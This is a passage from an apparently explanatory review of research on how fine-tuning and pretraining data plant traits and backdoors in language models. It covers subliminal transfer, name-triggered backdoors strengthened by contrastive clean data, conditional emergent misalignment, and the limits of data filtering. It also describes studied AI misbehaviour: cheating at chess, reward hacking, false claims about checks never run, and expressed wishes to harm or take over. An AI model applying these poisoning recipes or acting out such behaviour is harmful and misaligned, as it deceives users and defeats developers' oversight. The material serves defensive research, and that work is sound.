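Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank limits the number of independent directions in which it can change the model. Nief and colleagues found that intermediate ranks transmit the trait best. In a test where the teacher had a preference for wolves, 8.9% of a Qwen student's answers mentioned wolves before training. After training, the share was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. Training all the weights removed the effect, so Nief and colleagues call subliminal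 learning an artefact of LoRA.

The conclusion that the transfer depends on LoRA is too strong. Clarke and colleagues trained all the weights of Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, on number lists, some of which came from a teacher model instructed to answer in German. The student started answering in German in all nine runs, but later stopped completely in six. LoRA may still make the transfer more stable.

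Transfer also depends on the training method. Plain gradient descent did not produce it in Blank and colleagues' experiments or in Clarke and colleagues' German ones. Adam, a standard method that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, did. Blank and colleagues found that a few weights with very large gradients dominate plain gradient descent and obscure the small, consistent push towards the teacher's vector. They mention another team that obtained transfer with carefully tuned plain gradient descent, but they could not reproduce that result.

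A change of context can hide the trait. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student under a system prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 0.9% when tested with Qwen's usual prompt.

Clean lists can also nearly stop the transfer. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment in which this happened when a quarter of the lists came from a teacher with no special preference. If those lists had acted as random noise, the signal share would have been 0.75, and the student would have needed only about 1.8 times as much data. But the clean lists show the same task done without the trait, so they are consistent evidence against it.

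### Skills, backdoors and cheating

A student can already say that it likes cats, so passing on that preference only elicits something the student can already do. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether unrelated text could also teach a student something new. They used a small neural network with random weights to define an arbitrary function that turns four numbers into four others. A teacher learned the function from 50,000 examples, well enough to explain 92% of the variation in the answers. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered general instructions, and a filter removed all digits and task-related words from its responses.

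A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for this text explained 38% of the variation, compared with 27% for the best linear formula. Another student, trained only on the words the teacher had written, learned to reply with four numbers, but they explained none of the variation.

Improving an existing skill was easier. A copy of Qwen that counted letters well wrote 11,000 answers to unrelated questions. Training Qwen on these answers raised its accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 44.1%. After the same training with answers from an ordinary copy, accuracy was 26.6%. The skill did not transfer to Nemotron, a model with different weights, although Nemotron could learn to count letters from direct training.

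Number lists can also pass on a backdoor. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name. After training on the teacher's probabilities for 90,000 number lists, students answered 23.5% of prompts with female names in French, and none of the prompts with male names or no name. A student trained on the written numbers alone first showed the behaviour after about 3.4 million lists. The difference in the number of lists fits Chen and colleagues' explanation, though the two experiments also used different teachers.

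In another experiment, the teacher tended to cheat at chess by tampering with the game. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

A single steering vector seems to explain preferences better than skills. Dubiński and colleagues trained a vector directly on the arbitrary function, and it did about as well as the student on ordinary inputs. On inputs halfway between the whole numbers used in training, the vector explained 11% of the variation and the student explained 29%, so the student had learned something more general than this vector could represent.

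### Clean lists that create a backdoor

Clarke and colleagues distinguished the planted lists by the user's name. Their teacher, Qwen3-8B instructed to answer only in German, wrote 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael. The team then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users. A student trained on the combined set answered in German on 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

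They named this homeopathic learning, after the pseudoscientific belief that diluting a remedy strengthens it. The added lists are contrastive clean data, meaning harmless examples that are of the same kind as the planted ones but have neither the trigger nor the trait.

Longer training does not explain the result. A student trained on the 5,000 planted lists alone, for as many steps as the full mixture required, still gave no German answers. Training on 100,000 planted lists without clean ones produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time. The trigger was also necessary, since removing the names from all examples reduced the rate to zero in each of nine settings.

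A minimum number of planted lists is still necessary. With 100,000 clean lists, the effect appeared between 400 and 500 planted ones.

| Planted lists | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0% |
| 500 | 18.0% |
| 650 | 32.7% |
| 1,500 | 70.0% |
| 5,000 | 72.0% |

This minimum depends on the training settings. The runs in the table used batches of 128. With 500 planted lists and batches of 64 or fewer, no run learned the behaviour, even though smaller batches meant more training steps. The effect seems to require roughly one planted list per batch, so too much clean data can also weaken it. With 500 planted lists, increasing the clean lists from 25,000 to 200,000 reduced the highest rate in any run from 24% to 2%.

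Souly and colleagues' planted documents worked at far lower densities, possibly because they displayed the behaviour openly, whereas a number list gives only a faint hint of German.

### Birds, graders and digits

Three other experiments show that the effect does not depend on hidden signals from a teacher.

| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Planted examples only | With contrastive clean data |
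|---|---|---|
| Nineteenth-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digits misread as sevens | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the first experiment, 600 planted examples paired a request from Michael with an obsolete bird name from an 1838 book. The 20,000 clean examples paired other users' requests with names from the same book that are still in use. The student then often answered Michael's questions on other subjects as if it lived in the nineteenth century. However, the automatic judge flagged too many answers. When a person checked 220 answers it had flagged in related runs, only 55.5% showed a coherent persona.

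The second experiment used examples of reward hacking, in which an assistant exploits the way a task is graded. The trigger was an inoculation prompt, an explicit instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, used during training so that the model will associate the behaviour with the request. Each training set had 970 examples. When every example was planted, the student gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions under that prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When only 194 examples were planted and the other 776 were clean, the rate was 15.7%.

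For the third, Clarke and colleagues took a network that could already read handwritten digits and trained it further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label "7", along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. Adding 9,000 ordinary images of 0 to 4 made the network much more likely to read a patched 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7. When they instead added 9,000 images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the rate fell to 6.2%.

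Unrelated language data was also a poor substitute. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions produced no German answers, and general instructions had no effect in the bird experiment either. They had some effect in the reward-hacking experiment, where one set gave a rate of 9.7%. A set of maths problems gave 6.0%, no more than planted examples alone.

### Dividing the trait between task and trigger

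The digit experiment suggests why the clean data must resemble the planted data. When the training data had no ordinary images of 0 to 4, the network classified 83.5% of those digits as sevens even without a patch, because it had linked the label "7" to the shapes of the digits. Including ordinary images ruled out that link and left the patch as the best predictor of the label.

Clarke and colleagues describe this process with a simple regression model. Suppose each planted example shows one unit of the trait. The student can link part of it, b_task, to the kind of task and another part, b_trig, to the trigger. With n_p planted and n_c clean examples, and leaving out random variation, training minimises

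n_p(1 − b_task − b_trig)² + q·n_c·b_task² + a·b_task² + c·b_trig²

The first term penalizes the model for not reproducing the trait in the planted examples, and the second penalizes it for showing the trait in the clean ones. The number q measures how closely the clean task resembles the planted one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The last two terms penalize moving away from the original model. A name is a small part of a prompt, so linking the trait to the name takes a larger change than linking it to the task. We therefore assume that c is much larger than a.

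At the minimum, the unlearned part of the trait, the part linked to the task and the part linked to the trigger are in the proportions

1/n_p : 1/(a + q·n_c) : 1/c

Dividing the trigger's part by the total gives the fraction of the trait that the student links to the trigger:

L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Ordinary questions from Michael contain the trigger but not the number task, so only this fraction can make the model answer in German. With 5,000 planted examples, q = 1 and the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the trait divides as follows.

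| Clean examples | Linked to the task | Linked to the trigger (L) | Not learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 37% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 69% | 21% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 76% | 23% |

Clean data penalises linking the trait to the task, so most of the trait becomes linked to the trigger instead. However much clean data there is, L cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p), which is 0.77 for 5,000 planted examples and 0.25 for 500. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 0.03.

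Measurements inside the German students partly support this account. A student trained only on 100,000 planted lists never answered in German, but its activations moved slightly towards German for every name. In a student trained on the mixture, the shift for Michael was six times as large, while the shifts for other names were small and mostly in other directions.

### What the formula leaves out

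The formula does not account for batches or the optimiser, although both can determine whether the student learns anything. It also changes too gradually. Cutting the number of planted lists from 500 to 400 lowers L only from 0.25 to 0.21, but the German answers disappeared. To match that result, the formula would need a threshold below which the trait does not show.

Gemma-3-4b-it began to learn the German backdoor from about 50,000 planted lists alone, and with 200,000 it answered Michael in German every time. The formula doesn't predict this, because without clean data it keeps L below about 0.03 however many planted examples there are. When the teacher was misaligned instead of German-speaking, 4,743 planted and 95,257 clean lists produced misaligned answers to 70% of Michael's prompts, while 150,000 of each produced only 26%. This also contradicts the formula, which predicts that adding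 more examples of both kinds always helps a model learn the trait.

For a dataset of fixed size, L should peak when planted examples make up √q/(1 + √q) of the total, or half if q = 1. With 30,000 number lists, German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were planted. That peak would imply a q of about 0.18, which is surprisingly low for clean lists that answer the same kind of request. In a second set of runs, the peak came when 35% of the lists were planted, so its exact position is uncertain. The formula describes the general shape of the results better than it predicts the numbers.

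### Misbehaviour that dilution hides

In homeopathic learning, planted examples have little effect until the model trains on clean data. Other bad examples cause broad misbehaviour by themselves, and clean data can then confine it to particular contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes that contained poisonous ingredients only when the dish was fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, compared with none when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

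This can happen even when the clean data doesn't resemble the bad data. In another experiment, the team trained GPT-4o on a mix of code with security flaws and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. But when a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* also reports that misalignment appears more readily when training and test prompts have a similar functional structure.

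Clean data added afterwards had a stronger effect. After training on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions with the Python prompt, about ten times the rate without the prompt.

Inoculation prompts can become triggers too. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on 90 answers that fitted Hitler's biography and 3,000 harmless examples, with a system prompt about adopting an unexpected character in role-play. The test questions asked for the same answer format as the 90 examples. Most of the trained models almost never called themselves Hitler without the system prompt, but did so nearly every time with it. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the persona in a substantial share of answers, so some models seem to have responded more to the prompt's wording than to its meaning.

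Clarke and colleagues separated the effect of dilution from that of a trigger. After training on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, a student gave misaligned answers to 19–25% of general questions. Adding 30,000 ordinary examples reduced this to 3–6%, close to the original model's 4.8%. They then put a meaningless deployment tag on 6,000 examples of risky advice and added the same amount of ordinary data. The student gave misaligned answers 39–44% of the time with the tag and at most 3.6% of the time without it.

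In the running example, a developer might try to correct the model's false claims about the testing program Marlow by adding thousands of honest reports about other programs to the training data. Those reports would teach the model to be honest about checks in general, but they would also be contrastive clean data, and could strengthen the model's association between Marlow and false claims. Honest reports about Marlow would directly contradict the false ones.

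### Triggers without any clean data

A trigger can sometimes confine misbehaviour even when the fine-tuning data contains nothing harmless. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three models only on bad medical advice. Every request included an instruction to put the answer between start and end tags. The trained models gave misaligned answers to 12.2–22.8% of general questions when the instruction was present and to at most 1.0% when it was absent. Models trained on the same advice without tags gave misaligned answers 9.5–23.5% of the time. Adding harmless medical examples to the tagged advice made little difference.

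The separation was weaker for risky financial advice, where misaligned answers still occurred in 6.25–16.25% of cases without the trigger. Saxena suggests that financial ideas are too common in general knowledge for a model to isolate.

These models had already trained on ordinary conversations without tags, which may have provided the contrast that the new data lacked. An explicit formatting instruction is also a much more prominent feature than a name. In the regression model, a prominent trigger corresponds to a small c, and if c is much smaller than a, the regression assigns most of the trait to the trigger even without clean data.

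Saxena argues that the models respond to the trigger's meaning, because reworded triggers still worked. Rewording the tag instruction lowered the rate from 21.8% to 10.0–11.2%. Another trigger was an instruction to begin with "it looks like a duck", and variants about quacking or walking like a duck worked about as well. But every reworded tag instruction still named the tags, and every variant of the duck instruction contained the word "duck". The models may have responded to those words rather than to the meaning of the whole instruction.

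Other results suggest that, without clean data, an unwanted behaviour does not always stay confined to its trigger. Clarke and colleagues trained students on risky financial advice under a prompt that told them to be evil. At a low learning rate, the students gave misaligned answers 53.4% of the time with the prompt and 11.3% without it. At a higher learning rate, training with the prompt no longer reduced misalignment when the prompt was absent. Clarke and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with 90 planted examples, in which the unwanted persona appeared without its trigger unless the training data also included harmless examples.

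## How much relevant pretraining data a capability needs

A backdoor that makes a model write gibberish is one short rule, and 250 documents were enough to teach it. Knowledge of a subject such as virology consists of thousands of separate facts, and a model has to store each one. A model can be trained on such facts thousands of times and still not learn them if they make up too small a share of its training text.

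### A jump from almost nothing to most of it

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) invented large numbers of people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. They turned these facts into biographies of about 100 tokens, varied the wording each time, and mixed them with educational web text. After training a model on the mixture, they asked it to complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is". Guessing gives the right answer 0.44% of the time.

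In one set of runs, a 70-million-parameter model was trained on 32 billion tokens. The text included 320,000 biographies, repeated to make up a chosen share of it.

| Biographies' share of the text | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 10–20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Recall jumped more sharply in a model with 410 million weights trained on 1.28 million biographies, from almost nothing at a share of 30% to about 80% at 40%. Model size had a similar effect. With the share held fixed, small models recalled almost nothing, but above a certain size recall quickly rose past 60%.

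Training for longer hardly helped below the threshold. At a 20% share, the 70-million-weight model read 512 billion tokens and saw each biography about 3,000 times, but its recall stayed close to zero. No other text contradicted the biographies, so the majority-vote formula would predict that about ten examples of each fact are enough. The formula assumes that a learner adopts whatever the evidence supports, and doesn't account for the capacity needed to store it.

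A skill can need much less text than a set of facts. In another test, the training text included worked examples of finding the largest of 30 numbers. These made up less than about 0.01% of the text, but the 70-million-weight model learned to solve 60% of new problems from fewer than 3,500 examples. There are 10^60 possible lists of numbers, so the model must have learned the procedure. When the examples made up too small a share of the text, the model failed at this task too.

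### How facts compete for storage

The models had enough capacity to store the biographies. The five facts about each person contain about 46 bits, so 1.28 million people need about 58 million bits. Even at 2 bits per weight, one of the lower estimates of storage capacity, 410 million weights can store 820 million bits.

Gu and colleagues argue that the models used this room for something more valuable. They compare a model to someone packing a bag with a weight limit, who takes the items with the most value per kilogram. The value of a stored bit is how much it lowers the average loss. If a fact comes up f times per token of training text, storing one bit of it lowers the average loss by f bits.

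The alternative is to use that bit to predict ordinary web text better. The loss on web text typically falls with a model's storage M as

loss = C + A/M^α

where C, A and α are constants. One more bit of storage therefore lowers this loss by about

αA/M^(α+1)

An ideal learner stores the fact only if f is larger than this amount. The threshold frequency is therefore proportional to 1/M^(α+1). As a model grows, extra storage improves its predictions of web text less and less, so rarer facts become worth storing.

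The jump is sudden because every biography in the experiment appeared equally often, so all of them crossed the threshold at the same time. Facts in real text differ widely in frequency, so a model's overall knowledge of a subject would grow more gradually.

The proof applies to a learner that makes the best possible use of its storage, which gradient descent may not do. To test the prediction, the team trained models of several sizes on 10,000 biographies with widely varying frequencies. The threshold was inversely proportional to model size to the power of 1.152. This is fairly close to the predicted power of 1.283, which came from the loss on web text (α = 0.283). Larger published models in the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families had also learned facts about more obscure subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views, but the exact relationship varied between families.

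### One threshold in numbers

The 410-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing when 1.28 million biographies made up 20% of its training text. The team then deleted some biographies at random and repeated the others more often to fill the same 20%. With 800,000 biographies left, recall was 1.2%, and with 720,000 it was 39.8%. These scores seem to cover all 1.28 million people, including the deleted ones, so the model trained on 720,000 probably recalled about 70% of the facts it had seen.

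With 800,000 biographies, each one came up about once in 400 million tokens. With 720,000, each came up once in 360 million, so the threshold lies between these two frequencies. According to the fitted power law, a model ten times as large could learn facts that are about 14 times as rare, appearing roughly once in 5 to 6 billion tokens.

The law is less accurate when applied in the other direction. It predicts that the 70-million-weight model needs each biography to appear about once in 50 million tokens. But that model recalled 40% of the facts when each biography appeared once in 80 million tokens, and 7% when each appeared once in 107 million. The law is therefore a rough guide, and a long extrapolation from it could be far off.

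### Why a count was enough for triggers

A trigger rule improves a model's predictions more than a biographical fact that takes the same amount of storage. Knowing someone's employer helps predict a few tokens each time that person comes up, while knowing that gibberish follows a trigger changes the prediction of every token after it. The trigger rule could therefore be worth storing even if it came up so rarely that a biography seen equally often would not be.

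The two sets of results also conflict less than they seem to. The 250 documents made up a smaller share of the text for larger models, but the share needed to learn a fact also falls as models grow. If the amount of text is proportional to model size M, as in the backdoor experiments, and the threshold frequency is proportional to M^(−1.152), then the number of occurrences needed is proportional to M^(−0.152). A model ten times as large would need about 30% fewer occurrences, so the number would be nearly constant even though frequency determines whether the model learns the fact.

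This stops working if the text grows and the model does not. Each fact then becomes rarer while the threshold stays the same, and repeating the whole mixture doesn't help, as the 3,000 repetitions showed. In the backdoored models' training text, the planted documents were probably well above the threshold frequency. The smallest model had 600 million weights, and its training text contained a planted document about every 48 million tokens. The power law suggests that a model of that size can learn a biography that appears only once in about 600 million tokens. Doubling the text would still have left the planted documents common enough to learn.

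### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose 100,000 documents in a corpus contain knowledge that a developer wants to keep out of a model. A filter that catches 99% of them leaves 1,000, four times the number that taught a model a backdoor. How much a model can learn from those 1,000 depends on how many different things they cover.

If all the documents demonstrate the same simple procedure, the model still trains on 1,000 examples of it and may well learn it. If they cover 100 facts equally, about ten documents per fact remain. If they cover 10,000 facts, with ten documents for each, the filter removes every document for about 90% of the facts, and nearly all the other facts are left with one document.

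The power law gives a rough estimate of how much larger a model must be to offset filtering. A filter with 99% recall catches 99% of the relevant documents, which makes each fact 100 times rarer. A model about 55 times as large would have a threshold 100 times lower, so it could learn from the filtered text roughly what the smaller model would have learned from the unfiltered text. With 98% recall, a model 30 times as large would be enough, so raising recall from 98% to 99% nearly doubles the model size needed.

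All of this assumes that the filter misses documents at random. If it misses every document that uses an unusual name for one technique, that technique stays as common as before. The 1,000 remaining documents could then teach the model one part of the subject thoroughly.

### Models that never read about a subject

O'Brien and colleagues' 6,178-term blocklist had a recall of about 98% in tests. At that rate, it would miss about 2,000 of every 100,000 relevant documents. Recall on ordinary web pages may be lower, because the test included only web pages the blocklist had already flagged and so excluded any relevant ones it misses.

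The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which came from a smaller collection with more scientific text. They tested the models on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. One version of the test showed the model four possible answers together, and the other had it rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. Guessing gives about 25% accuracy on both.

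| Filter | Four answers shown | Answers rated separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Blocklist throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist, with a classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The classifier put back some of the documents that the blocklist had flagged, so the last model was trained on more scientific text than the second. But the two models' average scores on the proxy questions were about the same.

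An attacker with access to a model's weights could try to teach it the missing knowledge. To simulate this, the team fine-tuned the models on 24,453 relevant scientific papers twice, for a total of 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this throughout, whereas earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, typically fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text also undid one such safeguard but had no effect on the filtered models, which suggests that their knowledge was missing rather than hidden.

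This is good evidence that 1,000 stray documents would teach such a model little of a broad subject. At 1,000 tokens each, they would total a million tokens, about 1/300 of what the attack used. The comparison is inexact because fine-tuning changed the weights in steps at most a fifteenth of the peak step size in pretraining. The questions also covered the subject broadly, so a model could have learned one technique well without raising its score much.

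The filtered models lacked facts but could still use facts they were given. When the team put a paper's summary into the prompt, they answered questions about it well. The team also added deliberately false biology documents to the training data, expecting scores to fall further, but the scores often rose. The false documents may have helped the models guess which answers looked plausible.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the data, but not for tendencies such as toxicity. In other researchers' experiments, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. Success in filtering out biological knowledge is therefore weak evidence that a filter would prevent the false claims in the running example.

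### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or delete a whole text, even if only one sentence in a document about gardening mentions a disease. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In another, a placeholder also replaced those tokens in the text.

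The study measured the effect as a compute slowdown, the ratio of the computation spent on a filtered model to the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30, and replacing tokens gave more than 7,000. Computation in these runs grew roughly as the square of model size, so a slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 21 million weights. The smallest model in the study was three times that size, so the 7,000 figure probably depends on extending a fitted line beyond the data.

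Filtering became more effective as the models grew. This is compatible with the power law for rare facts because the slowdown compares filtered models with unfiltered ones, which also improve with size. A larger filtered model can learn more medicine than a smaller one and still fall further behind its unfiltered counterpart. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if models grow large enough to learn from the few examples that a filter misses.

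They also tested how much filter errors matter. Their classifier was already wrong about 11% of tokens, judged by the labels used to train it. They flipped some of its decisions at random, in both directions, and trained models with up to 521 million weights on the resulting data. The first few errors made filtering much less effective, and further errors had less and less effect.

The example with 100,000 documents suggests why. If the filter has 99% recall and each of its decisions then flips with probability r, a fraction 0.01(1 − r) + 0.99r of the relevant documents remains.

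| Decisions flipped | Relevant documents left |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| 1% | 1,980 |
| 10% | 10,800 |
| 20% | 20,600 |

Flipping 1% of the decisions nearly doubles the number of relevant documents left. Once 10% are flipped, the share has to rise to 20% to double the number again.

Each error in a filter's decisions either lets relevant text through or deletes harmless text, so random errors there do not cancel as random labels do in training. Errors in the labels used to train the filter can cancel, however. Rathi and Radford had a small model label tokens and trained a larger classifier on those labels, and the larger classifier was more accurate than the small model. When they repeated this with whole documents, the larger classifier was less accurate than the small model.

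A developer with a mediocre classifier can still get high recall by removing everything that looks slightly suspicious. Rathi and Radford tried cut-offs that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Stricter filtering made models worse at everything, but larger models lost little general ability relative to the medical knowledge they lost. A strict filter removes nearly all the medical text but leaves some of everything else, and larger models can learn more from what remains.

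### Unsafe images from a filtered collection

Image generators show a different pattern. In *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026), a model trained only on images that a filter had judged safe still produced unsafe ones. The team trained the same generator, with 1.2 billion weights, on collections with different shares of unsafe images, such as violence, nudity and self-harm. They then gave each model 1,000 ordinary prompts and 9,000 that tried to elicit unsafe images. LlavaGuard, an automatic judge, labelled both the training images and the generated ones.

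| Unsafe training images | Unsafe images produced |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

On ordinary prompts, about 1% of each model's images were unsafe, so the models differed only on the other prompts. Tripling model size made almost no difference.

As with the biographies, the share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output in a collection of 8 million and 26.2% in a collection of one million. Repetition could also explain this difference, because all models trained for the same number of steps and so saw each image in the smaller collection about eight times as often. Friedrich and colleagues therefore trained another model, with 0.6% unsafe images, for twice as long. It saw unsafe images twice as many times, but its rate of unsafe output rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%.

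There was no sign of a threshold, however. The first 1.2% of unsafe images had a larger effect than the last 4.6%. A model that can already draw people, objects and settings may need to store little new information to draw an unsafe picture.

### What keeps the rate above zero

Some of the 16.6% could come from unsafe training images that LlavaGuard missed. To check, the team used three more judges and deleted every image that any of the four flagged as unsafe. This removed another 14.7% of the collection but lowered the rate only to 13.6%. Missed images therefore seem to explain a small part of the rate, unless all four judges miss the same kinds of image.

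Friedrich and colleagues also note that a majority of the three additional judges flagged only 1.0% of the images in the original 0% collection, which they consider far too few to explain the result. This argument is less convincing than the test with all four judges, because in their own experiment a share of just 1.2% added four percentage points.

The generator also got knowledge from its text encoder, a separate model that turns the prompt into numbers. Other developers had trained this encoder on other data, which the filter never touched. Replacing it with SafeCLIP, an encoder trained to ignore unsafe concepts, lowered the rate from 16.6% to 9.6%. An ordinary CLIP model gave 14.7%, so part of the drop came from using a different type of encoder.

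Friedrich and colleagues attribute most of the remainder to composition, in which the generator combines harmless elements into an unsafe image. For example, a model that has seen people, kitchen knives and red paint could draw a stabbing. Differences between categories support this explanation. Nudity and sexual content became more common in the output as their share of the training data rose, as one would expect if a model needs examples to draw them well. Hateful and self-harm images showed no such trend, and their meaning often depends on how ordinary elements are combined.

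But judge error probably explains some of the images counted as unsafe too. The four judges flagged between 9.2% and 19.3% of the same model's output. Measurements during training give stronger evidence. After 25,000 steps, LlavaGuard flagged 33.5% of the images from a model trained on the 0% collection, but after 100,000 steps it flagged only 15.6%. The model is unlikely to have learned more about violence or nudity at the earlier stage than at the later one, so the judge was probably flagging badly formed pictures. The team noticed a similar problem when excessive fine-tuning filled another model's images with visual artefacts that the judge flagged.

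Tests can also overstate what a language model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that three other models could answer 32% of the original biology questions correctly from the answer options alone. The model whose training data was filtered with the blocklist throughout scored 49% on those questions and 35% on the rest. Without this split, a developer might have blamed the higher combined score on documents that the filter had missed.

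Having people rate a sample of images from the 0% model would help separate composition from errors by the judge. This matters because a stricter filter can remove only the part that comes from missed images, which was about three of the 16.6 percentage points in this experiment.

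## Behaviours the model can already produce

Any large language model is trained on text about liars, careless programmers and villains, and can already write like each of them. Further training only has to make such behaviour more likely, which can take far fewer examples than teaching the model something new. If the model lacks a fact about viruses, for example, it can learn that fact only from text that contains it.

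### Prior odds

Bayes' rule gives the odds of a hypothesis after new evidence:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose the odds are 1 to 1,000,000 that an assistant habitually claims to have run checks it never ran, and each training example is twice as probable if it has this habit as if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so each example doubles the odds. Twenty examples multiply the odds by about a million, which makes them roughly even, and ten more raise them to about 1,000 to 1. A learner that starts with 2^1,000 equally plausible rules would need 1,000 such examples to reach even odds on one of them.

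| Odds at the start | Examples needed at 1.1 to 1 each | At 2 to 1 | At 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 73 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 145 | 20 | 3 |
| 1 to 1,000,000,000,000 | 290 | 40 | 6 |

If each example favours the behaviour by 2 to 1, making the behaviour a thousand times less likely at the start adds only ten to the number of examples needed. The strength of each example can matter more. If an honest assistant makes a false claim in one report out of 1,000 and a dishonest one does so in half of its reports, each false claim favours dishonesty by 500 to 1, and three are more than enough. A model starting from scratch could use this evidence only after learning to tell honest reports from dishonest ones.

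Unrelated documents have a likelihood ratio of 1 and leave the odds unchanged, which fits the nearly constant number of planted documents needed in the backdoor experiments. Truthful reports about checks lower the odds. With random label noise and a signal share of s, the log odds rise by about 2s² per example on average. Overcoming prior odds of 1 to 1,000,000 then takes about 690 examples at s = 0.1 and 69,000 at s = 0.01. Higher prior odds reduce the number of examples needed, but that number still scales as 1/s².

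*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) derives a similar rule for training that rewards some answers and penalises departures from the original model. Training changes the log odds of one answer over another by the difference in their rewards divided by β, the strength of the penalty. An answer that starts a million times less likely than another overtakes it only if its reward is at least 13.8β higher.

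Anthropic's *persona selection model* applies the same reasoning to whole characters. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many kinds of people. Later training makes some of these characters more likely to appear as the assistant, depending on how likely each would be to give the training answers.

### Where fine-tuning departs from the calculation

A Bayesian learner counts each example once, while gradient descent changes the weights every time the example comes up, so training repeatedly on one example can have a large effect. Bayes' rule has no learning rate, but the learning rate strongly affected how many planted examples GPT-3.5 Turbo needed. Under Bayes' rule, unrelated text should not affect the odds, but Pythia's planted switch to German became less reliable during further training on clean text.

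The calculation also compares only two possibilities, that the assistant has the habit or that it doesn't. If 20% of the training reports contain false claims, an assistant that makes false claims 20% of the time, or only in certain situations, fits the data better than either.

The examples may also be consistent with a broader or narrower habit than the one they show. Either a malicious or a careless programmer could write a program with a security flaw. In the first demonstration of emergent misalignment, in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then sometimes answered unrelated questions by expressing a wish to harm people or take over the world.

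*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* gives some evidence that such training strengthens characters the model had already learned. It compared activations before and after fine-tuning and found several features associated with misaligned characters, including one for a toxic character. The effect also appeared in models without safety training, so the loss of that training can't fully explain it.

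### How much bad data it takes

If each bad example is evidence for a malicious character and each good example is equally strong evidence against it, the malicious character should become more likely than not when bad examples slightly outnumber good ones. For example, if each example changes the odds by a factor of 2, then 3,010 bad examples and 2,990 good ones would overcome starting odds of 1 to 1,000,000 for the malicious character.

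In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on code, finance, health or legal examples, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were correct. Outside coding, they used both obvious and subtle errors. Noticeable moral misalignment appeared in finance, health and law only when more than 75% of the examples were wrong. In coding, no mixture had a noticeable effect on moral alignment.

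GPT-4o's skill in the three non-coding subjects rose sharply when the share of correct examples went from 10% to 25%, then levelled off. A minority of correct examples was therefore enough to preserve much of the model's existing skill.

The paper concludes that performance and safety fall dramatically when just 10% of the data is wrong, but its results section describes the effects of 10–25% wrong data as insignificant. The comparison behind this conclusion is also unfair, because the result for 100% correct data comes from the original GPT-4o, without any fine-tuning. The gap between it and the model trained on 90% correct data could come from fine-tuning itself.

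The apparent threshold may also depend on the test, which used only the model's most likely answers and could miss malicious answers that were less likely. Activations can change at much lower proportions of bad data, as they did in the Llama models trained on 5% bad medical advice.

### Stopping before the misbehaviour spreads

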